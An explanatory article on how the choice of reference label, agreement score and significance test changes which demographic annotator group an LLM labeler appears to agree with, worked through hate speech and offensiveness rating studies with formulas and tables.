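# Metrics for deciding which annotator group an AI labeler agrees with

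## What it means for an AI labeler to agree with a group

An AI labeler is a model that labels or rates a text in place of a human annotator. The model is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the text is often a social media comment. The model may label the text "toxic" or "not toxic", or rate it from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). According to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), researchers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators, or alongside them, to detect toxicity and rate offensiveness.

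A researcher sends the model the text, the question that the human raters answered and the permitted answers, and a program extracts the label from the reply. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) kept the human raters' wording and added an instruction to begin with a valid option and then briefly explain the rating. It did not tell the model to answer as a woman, a Black reader or anyone else. Most studies of models as labelers use this approach, called default prompting, partly because people who label data seldom know beforehand which traits of a reader will matter.

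An AI labeler's labels affect both moderation and the training of other models. A moderation system can hide a comment because of its label, or pass it to a human moderator. Developers use toxicity classifiers to decide what text goes into a dataset, and *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) warns that this filtering can marginalise minority voices. Language models also judge other language systems and produce training labels in bulk, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes. A model trained on such labels learns the idea of toxicity behind them. There are still decent reasons to use an AI labeler, since it can cost less than hiring people and spares them from reading abuse all day.

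### Why human raters disagree

It matters whose judgments a model reproduces because people rarely agree about toxicity. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counts how often every rater of a message chose the same point on the scale in four moderation datasets. Raters were unanimous on 1.9% of tweets rated for hate speech, 11.4% of YouTube comments rated for acceptability, 36.3% of tweets rated for violence, and 0.5% of comments rated for offensiveness. The offensiveness dataset had about 32 raters per message, compared with five or six in the others, which makes unanimity much less likely.

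Some disagreement between raters is noise, since raters misread things and get tired, and some comes from texts that fit no category well. But some comes from raters' different ideas of what is offensive. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an elderly woman who might take offence at a message addressed to a "bro" where a teenage boy would not. Knowledge matters too. For example, a toxicity tool built around American English can miss "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) points out that high disagreement on a text may reflect either difficulty or a real difference of view, and the spread of ratings alone does not show which.

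An annotator group is the set of raters in a dataset who share a recorded trait, such as race, gender, education or political view. To determine which group's judgments an AI labeler reproduces, a researcher has to choose which human answer to score the model against, which score to use, and how to compare scores between groups.

### The reference label

An AI labeler normally gives one answer per text, while a group gives several. Researchers score the AI labeler against a human answer called the reference label, which they can get in a few ways.

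The group mean is the average of the ratings that a group's members gave a text. It uses all the ratings, but on a five-point scale it is often a fraction such as 2.33, which a model restricted to whole numbers cannot match. The majority label is the answer that most members chose. It is always an answer that somebody gave, but it ignores the members who disagreed. When groups are pooled, it can ignore a whole group. If three raters from one group all call a comment toxic and six raters from another group call it harmless, the pooled majority label is "harmless" and does not reflect the first group's view at all. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) notes that the people who lose out from such pooling are often minorities. Computing a majority within each group avoids that particular loss.

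A researcher can also compare the model with one person's rating at a time, or with the group's whole rating distribution (the share of raters who chose each point on the scale), instead of a summary of the group's ratings.

Whether a model agrees with a group can depend on how the group's answers are summarized, as one post in the data of Santy and colleagues shows. Volunteers judged whether "Justice for yellow man lol" was hate speech, with "hate speech" coded as 1 and "not hate speech" as −1. The Asian, Black and Latino raters all called it hate speech. For White raters, the paper reports a mean of 0.33, which it translates as "not sure", and a variance of 1.33. These figures fit three raters, two answering "hate speech" and one "not hate speech". If that is what happened, none of the three was unsure, and the White majority label was "hate speech", the same as for the other three groups.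 A model that gave this label would match the majority and two of the three individuals but differ from the mean by 0.67.

Panel size, the number of raters from one group who rated a given item, is part of the problem here, because one more White rater could have moved the mean to 0 or to 0.5.

### The score

The score is easier to understand with a simple reference label. Suppose one rater from group A and one from group B each rate the same five comments from 1 to 5. For each comment, a group's mean, majority label and individual rating are then the same number.

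| Comment | Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The model's rating is one point harsher than group A's on every comment. It matches group B's rating on four of the five comments and differs by three points on the fifth. Which group does the model agree with?

Individual agreement is the share of single human ratings that the model's label matches exactly. Here it is 0 out of 5 for group A and 4 out of 5 for group B.

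Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, regardless of direction. With $m_i$ for the model's rating of comment $i$, $g_i$ for the group's rating and $n$ for the number of comments,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - g_i|.$$

The AI labeler is off by 1 on every item for group A, so its error is 1.0. For group B, its error is 3/5, or 0.6. A lower error means closer agreement, so the labeler again agrees more with group B.

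Pearson correlation measures something else, namely how far two sets of ratings rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the comments. The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when the points fall on a rising straight line. The model's average is 3.6, and its squared deviations from that average add up to 5.2. Group A's average is 2.6 and its deviations are the same as the model's, so $r = 5.2/5.2 = 1.00$. Group B's average is 3.0, its squared deviations add up to 4, and the products in the numerator add up to 1.0, so $r = 1/\sqrt{5.2 \times 4} \approx 0.22$.

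| Score | Group A | Group B | Closer to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.22 | A |
| Individual agreement | 0% | 80% | B |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.6 | B |

The reversal happens because correlation uses only deviations from each side's own average. Adding a point to all of the model's ratings also raises its average by a point, so the deviations and $r$ don't change. A constant difference in severity therefore doesn't lower $r$, but a model that is always one point too harsh scores zero on individual agreement.

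Either treatment can be appropriate, depending on how the ratings are used. If a forum removes only the worst of the five comments, the model and group A would both remove comment 4, which group B rates among the mildest. If the forum instead removes every comment rated 4 or higher, the model would remove comments 3, 4 and 5, group B would remove 3 and 5, and group A would remove only 4. The model then differs from group B on one comment and from group A on two. Correlation is the more relevant score when the outcome depends on the order of the comments, but the level of the ratings also matters when there is a fixed cut-off.

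Subtracting one point from each of the model's ratings would make them match group A's perfectly, so the mismatch with group A is arguably the less serious one. But the same subtraction would reduce individual agreement with group B from 80% to zero, so somebody still has to decide whose level of severity the labeler should use.

Exact matching counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by four. Alipour and colleagues accept this limit in the part of their study that uses exact matches, because about 60% of the annotations match perfectly anyway. Exact matching also cannot distinguish between groups on some items. Lai and colleagues call a label a "ghost prediction" when no human rater of that text chose it. Individual agreement on such a text is zero for every group, even if the model's label is close to one group's ratings and at the opposite end of the scale from another's.

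Mean absolute error reflects the size of a miss, but it counts three misses of one point the same as one miss of three points. Squaring the misses before averaging them would penalise the larger miss more heavily. For the five comments, the mean squared error is 1.0 for group A and 1.8 for group B, so by this metric the labeler again agrees more with A.

### Comparing two groups' scores

The alignment gap is the difference between a model's scores against two groups on the same metric. In the example, the gap in correlation is large, at 0.78, but it is entirely due to comment 4, so it may not appear in another batch of comments.

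A confidence interval is the usual way to express this doubt. It is a range around an estimate, built by a method that would capture the true value in, say, 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The bootstrap gives such a range without repeating the study. We draw five comments at random from the original five, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. We compute the gap on this new set, then repeat both steps a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a 95% bootstrap interval. If it includes zero, the data are not enough to tell which group is ahead.

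Comment 4 is absent from about a third of these bootstrap draws ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Group B then matches the model on all the remaining comments, and its correlation is also practically always 1.00, so the interval for the gap in correlation starts at zero. The interval for the gap in mean absolute error runs from 0.8 in A's favour to 1.0 in B's. Only the interval for the gap in individual agreement excludes zero, with B ahead by 40 to 100 percentage points. Five comments are far too few for a trustworthy bootstrap, but the arithmetic shows that the choice of score affects both which group comes first and how certain the result looks.

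Redrawing can test whether a result depends on the particular comments or on the particular raters, depending on which are redrawn. Alipour and colleagues redrew the annotations for each pair of groups 1,000 times. Occhipinti and colleagues redrew average scores 2,000 times, using one average for each combination of model, prompt setting, task and group. Both call the result a 95% interval, but the intervals cover different uncertainty.

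Not every study tests the difference between groups. Santy and colleagues rank groups by how strongly their labels correlate with the model's, and test each correlation for statistical significance. A significant result is evidence only that the correlation isn't zero. It doesn't show whether the first-ranked group agrees with the model more than the second does. Alipour and colleagues also test the difference between correlations, using Steiger's Z, which is designed for two correlations that share a variable (here, the model's labels).

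A regression can also estimate how agreement differs between groups while holding other recorded factors fixed. Brown and colleagues did this with the raters' gender, race and education and the amount of disagreement on each text. This method is meant to control for confounders, which are factors linked both to group membership and to agreement with the model. For example, if the raters in one group happened to receive harder comments, a labeler would probably agree with them less often, whatever their views.

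### Studies that name different groups

Published studies combine these choices in different ways and differ on which group models agree with most. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) finds models closest to White raters, and Occhipinti and colleagues find the same with newer models. Alipour and colleagues report that the 2023 version of the paper by Sun and colleagues also found models closer to women when rating offensiveness. Schäfer and colleagues did not find this in the same dataset. Alipour and colleagues also report that, in the hate speech results of Santy and colleagues, models were closest to Asian Americans. Brown and colleagues find no substantial tilt toward any group.

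Many of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they are poor evidence about what current labelers do but still useful evidence about the metrics. Lo and colleagues call evaluation practice in this field "fragmented", and differences in method are an obvious possible cause of the conflicting answers. They may not be the only one, because Brown and colleagues used the same score throughout and the group that their models agreed with more still changed from one dataset to the next.

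## Hate speech posts in NLPositionality: correlation against exact agreement

Three of the studies with conflicting results on race scored models on the same hate speech posts. For GPT-4, Santy and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation with Asian American raters than with White raters. For a newer model, Alipour and colleagues ranked either White or Asian raters first, depending on how they summarised each group's ratings. Brown and colleagues counted exact matches with individual raters and found that models agreed less often with White raters than with everyone else. Because the posts are the same, the metric is an obvious possible explanation, but the studies also differ in other ways.

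### The posts and the volunteers

The posts come from Dynahate, a dataset for training hate speech detectors. Santy and colleagues sampled 300 posts from its later rounds, in which annotators wrote examples of implicit hate, which is harder to detect. People were likely to disagree about such posts. Half of the sample is labeled "hateful" in Dynahate, and the hateful posts are spread evenly over the groups they target. Both later studies report 299 posts, so one post seems to have been dropped.

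The raters come from Lab in the Wild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in online experiments, mostly to learn about themselves. The hate speech experiment opened in August 2022 under the title "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech? Let's find out!" Participants read a definition and some examples, then labeled each post "hate speech", "not sure" or "not hate speech". After each answer, the site showed them how an AI system and other people from their country had answered. This presumably kept participants interested, but it may also have shifted their later answers toward the AI system's.

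For the 2023 paper, 484 people gave 5,005 ratings. Only people in the United States saw the site's optional question about ethnicity. For each ethnic group, the table gives the number of ratings, the average number per post, and the group's correlation with three systems. Perspective API and Rewire API are online services that score text for toxicity or hate.

| Group | Ratings | Per post | GPT-4 | Rewire | Perspective |
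|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,831 | 6.1 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Asian | 644 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Black | 287 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Native American | 65 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pacific Islander | 27 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

These ratings total 3,093, so at least 38% of the 5,005 have no ethnicity recorded. This gap matters in the study by Brown and colleagues.

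### The original finding

Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of a post and correlated the averages with each system's output. The claim that models were closest to Asian Americans is based on GPT-4's correlation of 0.39 with Asian raters, against 0.38 with White raters. A correlation of 0.38 over 300 posts has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.47, so a lead of 0.01 is practically a tie.

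Pacific Islanders had the highest correlation with GPT-4, at 0.57, higher than Asian Americans. But that figure was based on 27 ratings and wasn't statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests. Among the groups with more than a hundred ratings, Latino raters had the lowest correlation with GPT-4, at 0.31.

The group with the highest correlation also depends on the system. Rewire's scores correlated most with White raters, at 0.56 against 0.47 for Asian raters. Perspective's scores correlated least with White raters, which Santy and colleagues call unexpected. The metric, posts and raters were the same for both systems, so some of the conflicting findings in this literature must come from the systems. Dynahate's own labels, whose annotators were mostly White, correlated at 0.69 with White raters and 0.57 with Asian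 raters, a much clearer gap than GPT-4's.

### Group means against majority labels

Alipour and colleagues used 4,417 of the ratings, from 412 people. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question the volunteers had answered, with the same three options. For each group and post, they computed two reference labels, the group's mean rating rounded to the nearest option and its majority label. They then correlated each model's labels with each kind of reference label across the posts.

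They also checked that the models agreed with the raters well enough for the comparison to be meaningful. For each human rater, they removed that person's labels, recomputed the reference labels from everyone else's and correlated the two. On these posts, the models scored higher on this test than the average human. The published version, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025), adds a smaller open model, Solar. Its correlation with all raters together was only 0.24, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for Gemini, so its ranking of the groups isn't very informative.

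| Group | GPT-4o mini, mean | GPT-4o mini, majority | Gemini, mean | Gemini, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Hispanic | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Black | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

For the same ratings and model labels, White raters rank first in agreement with both models with group means, but Asian raters rank first with majority labels.

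The summaries differ because rounding creates "not sure" labels. For the "yellow man" post, the White raters' mean of 0.33 rounds to 0, or "not sure", although their majority label was probably "hate speech". Two Asian raters can't split two to one, so either they agree and the two summaries are identical, or they disagree and the majority label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Switching summaries therefore changes the two groups' reference labels on different posts, which can easily reverse a small lead.

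### Steiger's test and the bootstrap

To tell whether the model's labels correlate more strongly with White raters' labels than with Asian raters' labels, we need the uncertainty of the difference between the two correlations. The standard test for comparing two correlations assumes that they come from separate samples, but these two share the same model labels, and the two groups' labels also tend to rise and fall together. An unusual batch of posts that raises one correlation probably raises the other too, so their difference varies less than it would with separate samples.

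Steiger's Z allows for this. Write $r_W$ and $r_A$ for the model's correlations with White and Asian raters, $r_{WA}$ for the correlation between the two groups' labels, $\bar r$ for the average of $r_W$ and $r_A$, and $n$ for the number of posts. Each correlation first goes through Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which makes its sampling error close to normal. Then

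$$Z = \frac{(z_W - z_A)\sqrt{n-3}}{\sqrt{2(1-s)}}, \qquad s = \frac{r_{WA}(1-2\bar r^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar r^2(1-2\bar r^2-r_{WA}^2)}{(1-\bar r^2)^2}.$$

The term $s$ is the overlap between the two correlations. The more the groups' labels resemble each other, the larger $s$ is and the smaller the gap the test can detect. A $Z$ beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level, before correcting for multiple tests.

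Suppose that $r_{WA}$ is 0.6 and that both groups rated all 299 posts. For GPT-4o mini, White raters' lead with group means (0.66 against 0.65) then gives a $Z$ of about 0.3, and Asian raters' lead with majority labels (0.70 against 0.69) gives about −0.3. White raters would need a lead of about 0.07 to reach significance. Even if $r_{WA}$ were 0.9, the $Z$ values would be only about 0.5 and −0.5.

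Steiger's test uses the number of posts as its sample size and takes each group's label for a post as given. The bootstrap by Alipour and colleagues also covers the uncertainty about who happened to rate what. The 95% intervals for the Asian correlation minus the White correlation were:

| Model | Group means | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 to 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.15 to 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.12 |

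All four intervals include zero. For GPT-4o mini, changing the summary moved the gap between the groups by only 0.02, while each interval is at least 0.16 wide. The swap in the groups' order is therefore well within the error, and neither order is evidence about which group the model agrees with more.

The summary may still make a difference. Both columns come from the same ratings, so they share much of their error, and the change between them could be more certain than the values in either column. For Gemini, the gap moved by 0.11, from a White lead of 0.07 to an Asian lead of 0.04. To judge that shift, a researcher would have to compute both gaps in every redrawn sample and take an interval for the change.

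The lower correlation with Black raters is more robust. For GPT-4o mini, the interval for the correlation with Black raters minus the correlation with White raters runs from −0.34 to −0.09 with means and from −0.31 to −0.01 with majority labels. For Gemini, it runs from −0.38 to −0.10 with means, but from −0.27 to 0.03 with majority labels, which includes zero. However, Black raters supplied only about one rating per post. A single rating is noisier than a summary of six, and that noise lowers a correlation even when the model matches individuals in both groups equally often.

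### Exact agreement with each rater

Brown and colleagues didn't summarise the groups at all, and scored the models by individual agreement.

The study covers four datasets: the hate speech posts, 1,500 online comments rated for offensiveness and 3,718 emails rated for politeness (both from a collection called POPQUORN), and a sample of Wikipedia discussion comments rated for toxicity. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each labelled the texts under three prompts with the same meaning but different wording, which should give nine labels per text. The hate speech posts got 2,583 labels, exactly nine for each of 287 posts, so about a dozen posts may be missing from the analysis.

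The main analysis is a logistic regression for each model and dataset. With $p$ for the probability that the model's label matches a person's, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{White} + \beta_2\,\text{man} + \beta_3\,\text{college} + \beta_4\,\text{entropy} + \text{prompt}.$$

"White", "man" and "college" are 1 for raters with that trait and 0 for others. "Entropy" measures how much the raters of a text disagreed, and the last term adjusts for the prompt's wording. A negative $\beta_1$ means the model matches White raters less often than non-White raters of the same gender and education, on equally disputed texts.

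For the hate speech posts, $\beta_1$ was negative. The models were also less likely to agree with men and with college-educated raters. The results differed for the other datasets, as the table shows. Some of the politeness results weren't statistically significant.

| Dataset | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech posts | Non-White | Not men | No college |
| Offensive comments | White | Not men (GPT-4o mini only) | No college |
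| Polite emails | White | Not men | College |
| Wikipedia comments | No data | Men | No clear difference |

Within a dataset, the three models mostly leaned the same way. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the lean comes from the texts, the task or the pool of raters rather than from the models. That is reasonable, but three models trained on much of the same internet text could also share a lean that appears only on some kinds of text.

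The differences were small. Brown and colleagues report probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55 and conclude that a model was at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. These figures are probably regression coefficients converted to a probability scale, on which 0.5 means no difference between groups, because raw agreement rates would be unlikely to all fall so close to 0.5. If so, a value of 0.55 means that the odds of a match are 1.22 times as high for one group as for the other. A model that matched 70% of one group's ratings would then match about 74% of the other's.

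The observations in a model's regression are not independent, because each human rating can enter three times, once for each prompt, and each volunteer rated several posts. Standard errors calculated without accounting for this will be too small, so a small lean will look more certain than it is.

### Label entropy

The strongest predictor of agreement in this study, by a wide margin, was label entropy. If $p(x)$ is the share of a text's raters who chose answer $x$ and $n$ is the number of possible answers, then

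$$\text{label entropy} = \frac{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}{\ln n}.$$

For a yes-or-no question with six raters, entropy is 0 when all agree, 0.65 when they split 5–1, and 1 when they split 3–3. As entropy rose, the models matched fewer raters.

Much of this is arithmetic. On a text with a 3–3 split, any label matches exactly half of the raters. The best possible label matches 83% of raters on a 5–1 split and all of them on a unanimous text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a disputed text leaves fewer raters for a model to agree with. The regression can't separate this ceiling on agreement from the difficulty of the text.

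So the small size of the race differences is the better evidence that a rater's race is unimportant, and the large effect of entropy adds little. Brown and colleagues also repeated the regressions without entropy, in case it was hiding differences between groups, and the results barely changed.

The choice of model had a smaller and less consistent effect. On the hate speech posts, Llama and Gemini matched raters less often than GPT-4o mini did, but on the offensive comments Llama matched them more often. The choice of prompt had less effect than the choice of model.

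### How much of the conflict the metric explains

Both later studies include GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but they differ in much more than whether they use correlation or exact agreement, so the choice of metric may not explain the whole conflict.

| | Alipour and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Group's mean or majority | One person's rating |
| Score | Correlation | Exact match |
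| Question for the model | Is it hate speech? | Is it toxic? |
| Permitted answers | Three | Two |
| Raters | 412 | 1,082 |
| Groups | White, Asian, Black, Hispanic | White, non-White |
| Adjustments | None | Gender, education, entropy, prompt |

The data on raters' race is perhaps the biggest worry. Brown and colleagues count 296 White raters, 766 non-White raters and only 19 with no recorded race. In the ratings behind the 2023 paper, at least 38% had no recorded ethnicity, because the site didn't ask people outside the United States. Since Brown and colleagues have only 19 blanks, most of the others probably ended up in the non-White group.

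White raters make up 62% of the sample that Alipour and colleagues sorted into four ethnic groups. If the same share applied here, there would be roughly 180 Asian, Black and Hispanic raters alongside the 296 White raters. Nearly 600 of the 766 "non-White" raters would then have no recorded ethnicity, and some of them may well be White Europeans. In that case, the regression would mostly compare White Americans with all other raters.

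The total of 1,082 is also odd, because it's more than twice the 484 people who rated the hate speech posts for the 2023 paper. The site kept collecting ratings, so Brown and colleagues may have used a later, larger copy of the data. But 1,082 is also close to 1,096, the number of people Santy and colleagues report across their hate speech experiment and a separate one on moral judgments.

The studies also asked different questions, which could interact with the metric. Volunteers judged hate speech, and their instructions listed a complaint about a "shitty camera" as not hateful because swearing at a camera doesn't target a group of people. The models in the study by Brown and colleagues judged whether a post was "toxic", which is broader. A model that answers a broader question will probably say yes more often. It will then match more ratings from whichever group says "hate speech" more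 often, even if its ranking of posts from mild to severe is no closer to that group's. Correlation is less sensitive to a general difference in strictness. If non-White volunteers called more posts hateful, the broader question and the exact-match score together could produce the result on race.

"Not sure" answers may also distort the comparison between groups. The volunteers could answer yes, no or not sure, but the models could reply only yes or no, and Brown and colleagues describe the human labels as binary. If the "not sure" ratings stayed in the data, they could not match any model reply, so a group that was more often unsure would show lower agreement for that reason alone.

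There are two reasons to think that the metric does play some part. First, switching from means to majority labels changed Gemini's gap by 0.11 with everything else unchanged. Second, White raters had about three times as many ratings per post as Asian raters. This makes their group labels more stable and helps their correlation, but doesn't make any single White rater more likely to match the model, so it could help explain why White raters are ahead on correlation and behind on exact agreement.

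For gender, by contrast, correlation and exact agreement put the same group ahead, even with different prompts and raters. GPT-4o mini's correlation with group means was 0.67 for women and 0.63 for men, and Gemini's was 0.60 and 0.55. The intervals for these differences include zero, but the order is the same as in the exact-match regressions, where the models agreed less often with men.

Both studies put White raters ahead on the offensive comments from POPQUORN, so the reversal on race is specific to the hate speech posts. Any explanation based on the metric also has to account for why the same two metrics agree on the POPQUORN comments. The rater pool could explain this difference more easily, because the problem with missing ethnicities comes from how Lab in the Wild collected its data.

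### A rerun that would isolate the metric

The published figures are not enough to determine how much the metric contributed. Alipour and colleagues ran a regression on exact matches, but it pools all five of their datasets and gives no separate race result for these posts.

A rerun would need one fixed set of model labels, such as GPT-4o mini's answers to the same question the volunteers saw, with all three options. It would include only raters with a recorded ethnicity and keep the four ethnic groups separate. For each post, it would draw one White rater and one Asian rater at random, leaving out posts that lack either. With one rater per group, every way of summarizing a group's answers gives the same label, so panel size and the choice of summary can't affect the result. The rerun would then compute both correlation and exact agreement for each group from those same answers.

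Repeating the draw a few thousand times, and redrawing the posts each time, would show how often the top-scoring group differs between correlation and exact agreement. If it rarely differs, the choice between the two scores explains little of the conflict. Using all the raters and scoring against group means and majority labels would then show how much the summaries and unequal panels add to the conflict.

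The remaining differences could then be added back one at a time: merging the Asian, Black and Hispanic raters, adding the people with no recorded ethnicity to the "non-White" group, and asking the model about toxicity instead of hate speech. This would take only a few hundred model labels per prompt, since the human ratings already exist. If White raters scored lower than the "non-White" group only after the people with no recorded ethnicity were added, the result on race would be an artefact of how the researchers coded missing answers.

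## Offensive comments in POPQUORN: averages over unequal numbers of raters

The hate speech posts had about three White ratings for every Asian one. The imbalance is larger in POPQUORN, where a typical comment has six White raters and one Black rater. Four research teams have scored AI labelers on this dataset, and all found the models closer to White raters than to Black or non-White raters. As with the hate speech posts, the noise from smaller panels would create part of that gap even if a model agreed equally well with both groups.

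### The comments and the raters

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations for four language tasks, including rating emails for politeness and Reddit comments for offensiveness. The 1,500 Reddit comments come from Ruddit, an older dataset whose annotators picked the most and least offensive comments from small sets. Those choices give every comment a score from −1 to 1. Pei and Jurgens expected a rater's background to matter most for borderline comments, so they took more comments from the middle of the range than from the ends.

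The offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN come from 262 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample was matched to the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated 50 comments on a scale from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"), for a total of 13,036 ratings, or an average of 8.7 per comment.

The raters were a representative sample of a mostly White country, so most of them were White. Alipour and colleagues used 12,088 of the ratings, about eight per comment. White raters gave 79% of these, Black raters 13% and Asian raters 8%. The table combines these percentages with Sun and colleagues' counts of the comments that had at least one rater from each group. The two teams filtered the data slightly differently, so the last column is approximate.

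| Group | Ratings | Comments with any | Ratings per such comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,550 | 1,500 | 6.4 |
| Women | 6,220 | 1,488 | 4.2 |
| Men | 5,870 | 1,483 | 4.0 |
| Black | 1,580 | 1,003 | 1.6 |
| Asian | 950 | 708 | 1.3 |

Since each person rated 50 comments, the Black ratings come from only about 32 people and the Asian ratings from about 19.

In a regression that compares ratings of the same comment, Pei and Jurgens also found that Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.29 points higher than White raters' on average. They found no significant difference between men and women.

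### What each study measured

The studies of this dataset used different metrics. *Aligning with Whom?*, a 2023 preprint by Sun, Pei and colleagues, correlated the ratings of four models with each group's mean rating. The version the team published in 2025 tested nine models and used a new metric, the absolute error against the group's mean. It compared groups with a regression that allows each comment its own baseline error.

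Schäfer and colleagues randomly drew three individual ratings per comment and measured the absolute difference between each one and the model's rating. Their regression includes a separate baseline for each comment and each rater, and adjusts for age, education and occupation as well as race and gender.

| Study | Reference label | Score | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | Group mean | Pearson correlation | White | Women, slightly |
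| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Group mean | Absolute error | White, for most models | No clear difference |
| Schäfer and colleagues | One person's rating | Absolute distance | White over Black | No clear difference |
| Alipour and colleagues | Group's rounded mean or majority | Pearson correlation | White | No clear difference |
| Brown and colleagues | One person's rating | Exact match | White over non-White | Not men, for one model |

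The disagreement about women comes mostly from citing the 2023 preprint. In the 2025 version, Sun and colleagues report only a minor gender bias, and only for politeness. For offensiveness, eight of the nine models were closer to women, so the direction is much the same as in 2023. The difference was significant only for FLAN-UL2, at 0.05 points on the five-point scale. The preprint only compared correlations, while the 2025 version tested the difference.

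Even on politeness, the two teams' estimates are close. Sun and colleagues found GPT-4 closer to women by 0.065 points, which was highly significant. Schäfer and colleagues found GPT-4o and Claude closer to women by 0.05 points, which wasn't significant. Schäfer's team had fewer ratings, and their regression also allowed for some raters being generally further from the model than others.

### The correlations for race and gender

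Alipour and colleagues' correlations with group means and with majority labels were:

| Group | GPT-4o mini, mean | GPT-4o mini, majority | Gemini, mean | Gemini, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Asian | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Black | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Men | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

With group means, GPT-4o mini's correlation with Black raters is 0.25 below its correlation with White raters (95% interval for the difference: −0.29 to −0.19). With majority labels, the gap is about half as large and could be close to zero (95% interval: −0.19 to −0.03).

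Switching from means to majority labels also puts men ahead of women for Gemini. The interval for men minus women runs from −0.07 to 0.02 with means and from −0.02 to 0.09 with majority labels. Both intervals include zero, so the swap may be due to chance. Men and women have nearly the same number of ratings per comment, so panel size is unlikely to be the cause.

### Why a larger panel raises the correlation

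Suppose that, with an unlimited number of raters from a group, comment $i$ would get an average rating of $t_i$. One person's rating is then

$$x_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the difference between rater $j$ and the rest of the group. It covers carelessness as well as sincere disagreement. Write $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance of $t_i$ across comments and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance of the individual differences. The reliability of a single rating is

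$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

This is also the correlation we'd expect between two members of the group who rated the same comments.

Averaging over $k$ raters leaves $t_i$ unchanged but divides the variance of the individual differences by $k$. The reliability of the mean is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula.

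The individual differences are unrelated to the model's labels, so they don't change how the labels and the group's means vary together. But they do spread the means out, and that spread is in the denominator of the correlation. The result is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_k},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the model's correlation with the average of an unlimited panel. If two groups have the same $r_{\text{true}}$ and the same $\rho$, the one with more raters per comment will still have the higher observed correlation.

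### An illustration with POPQUORN's panel sizes

If $\rho$ is 0.3 for every group, then for White raters, with 6.4 ratings per comment, $R_k$ is 0.73 and its square root is 0.86. The observed correlation of 0.67 then implies a true correlation of about 0.78. For Black raters, with 1.6 ratings per comment, $R_k$ is 0.41 and its square root is 0.64. If the model agreed equally well with Black raters, the observed correlation would be $0.78 \times 0.64 \approx 0.50$.

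Panel size alone would thus lower 0.67 to 0.50, which is 0.17 of the 0.25 gap. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because it depends on the assumed $\rho$:

| Assumed $\rho$ | Expected correlation with Black raters at equal true alignment |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |

For panel size to explain the whole gap in this calculation, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.13.

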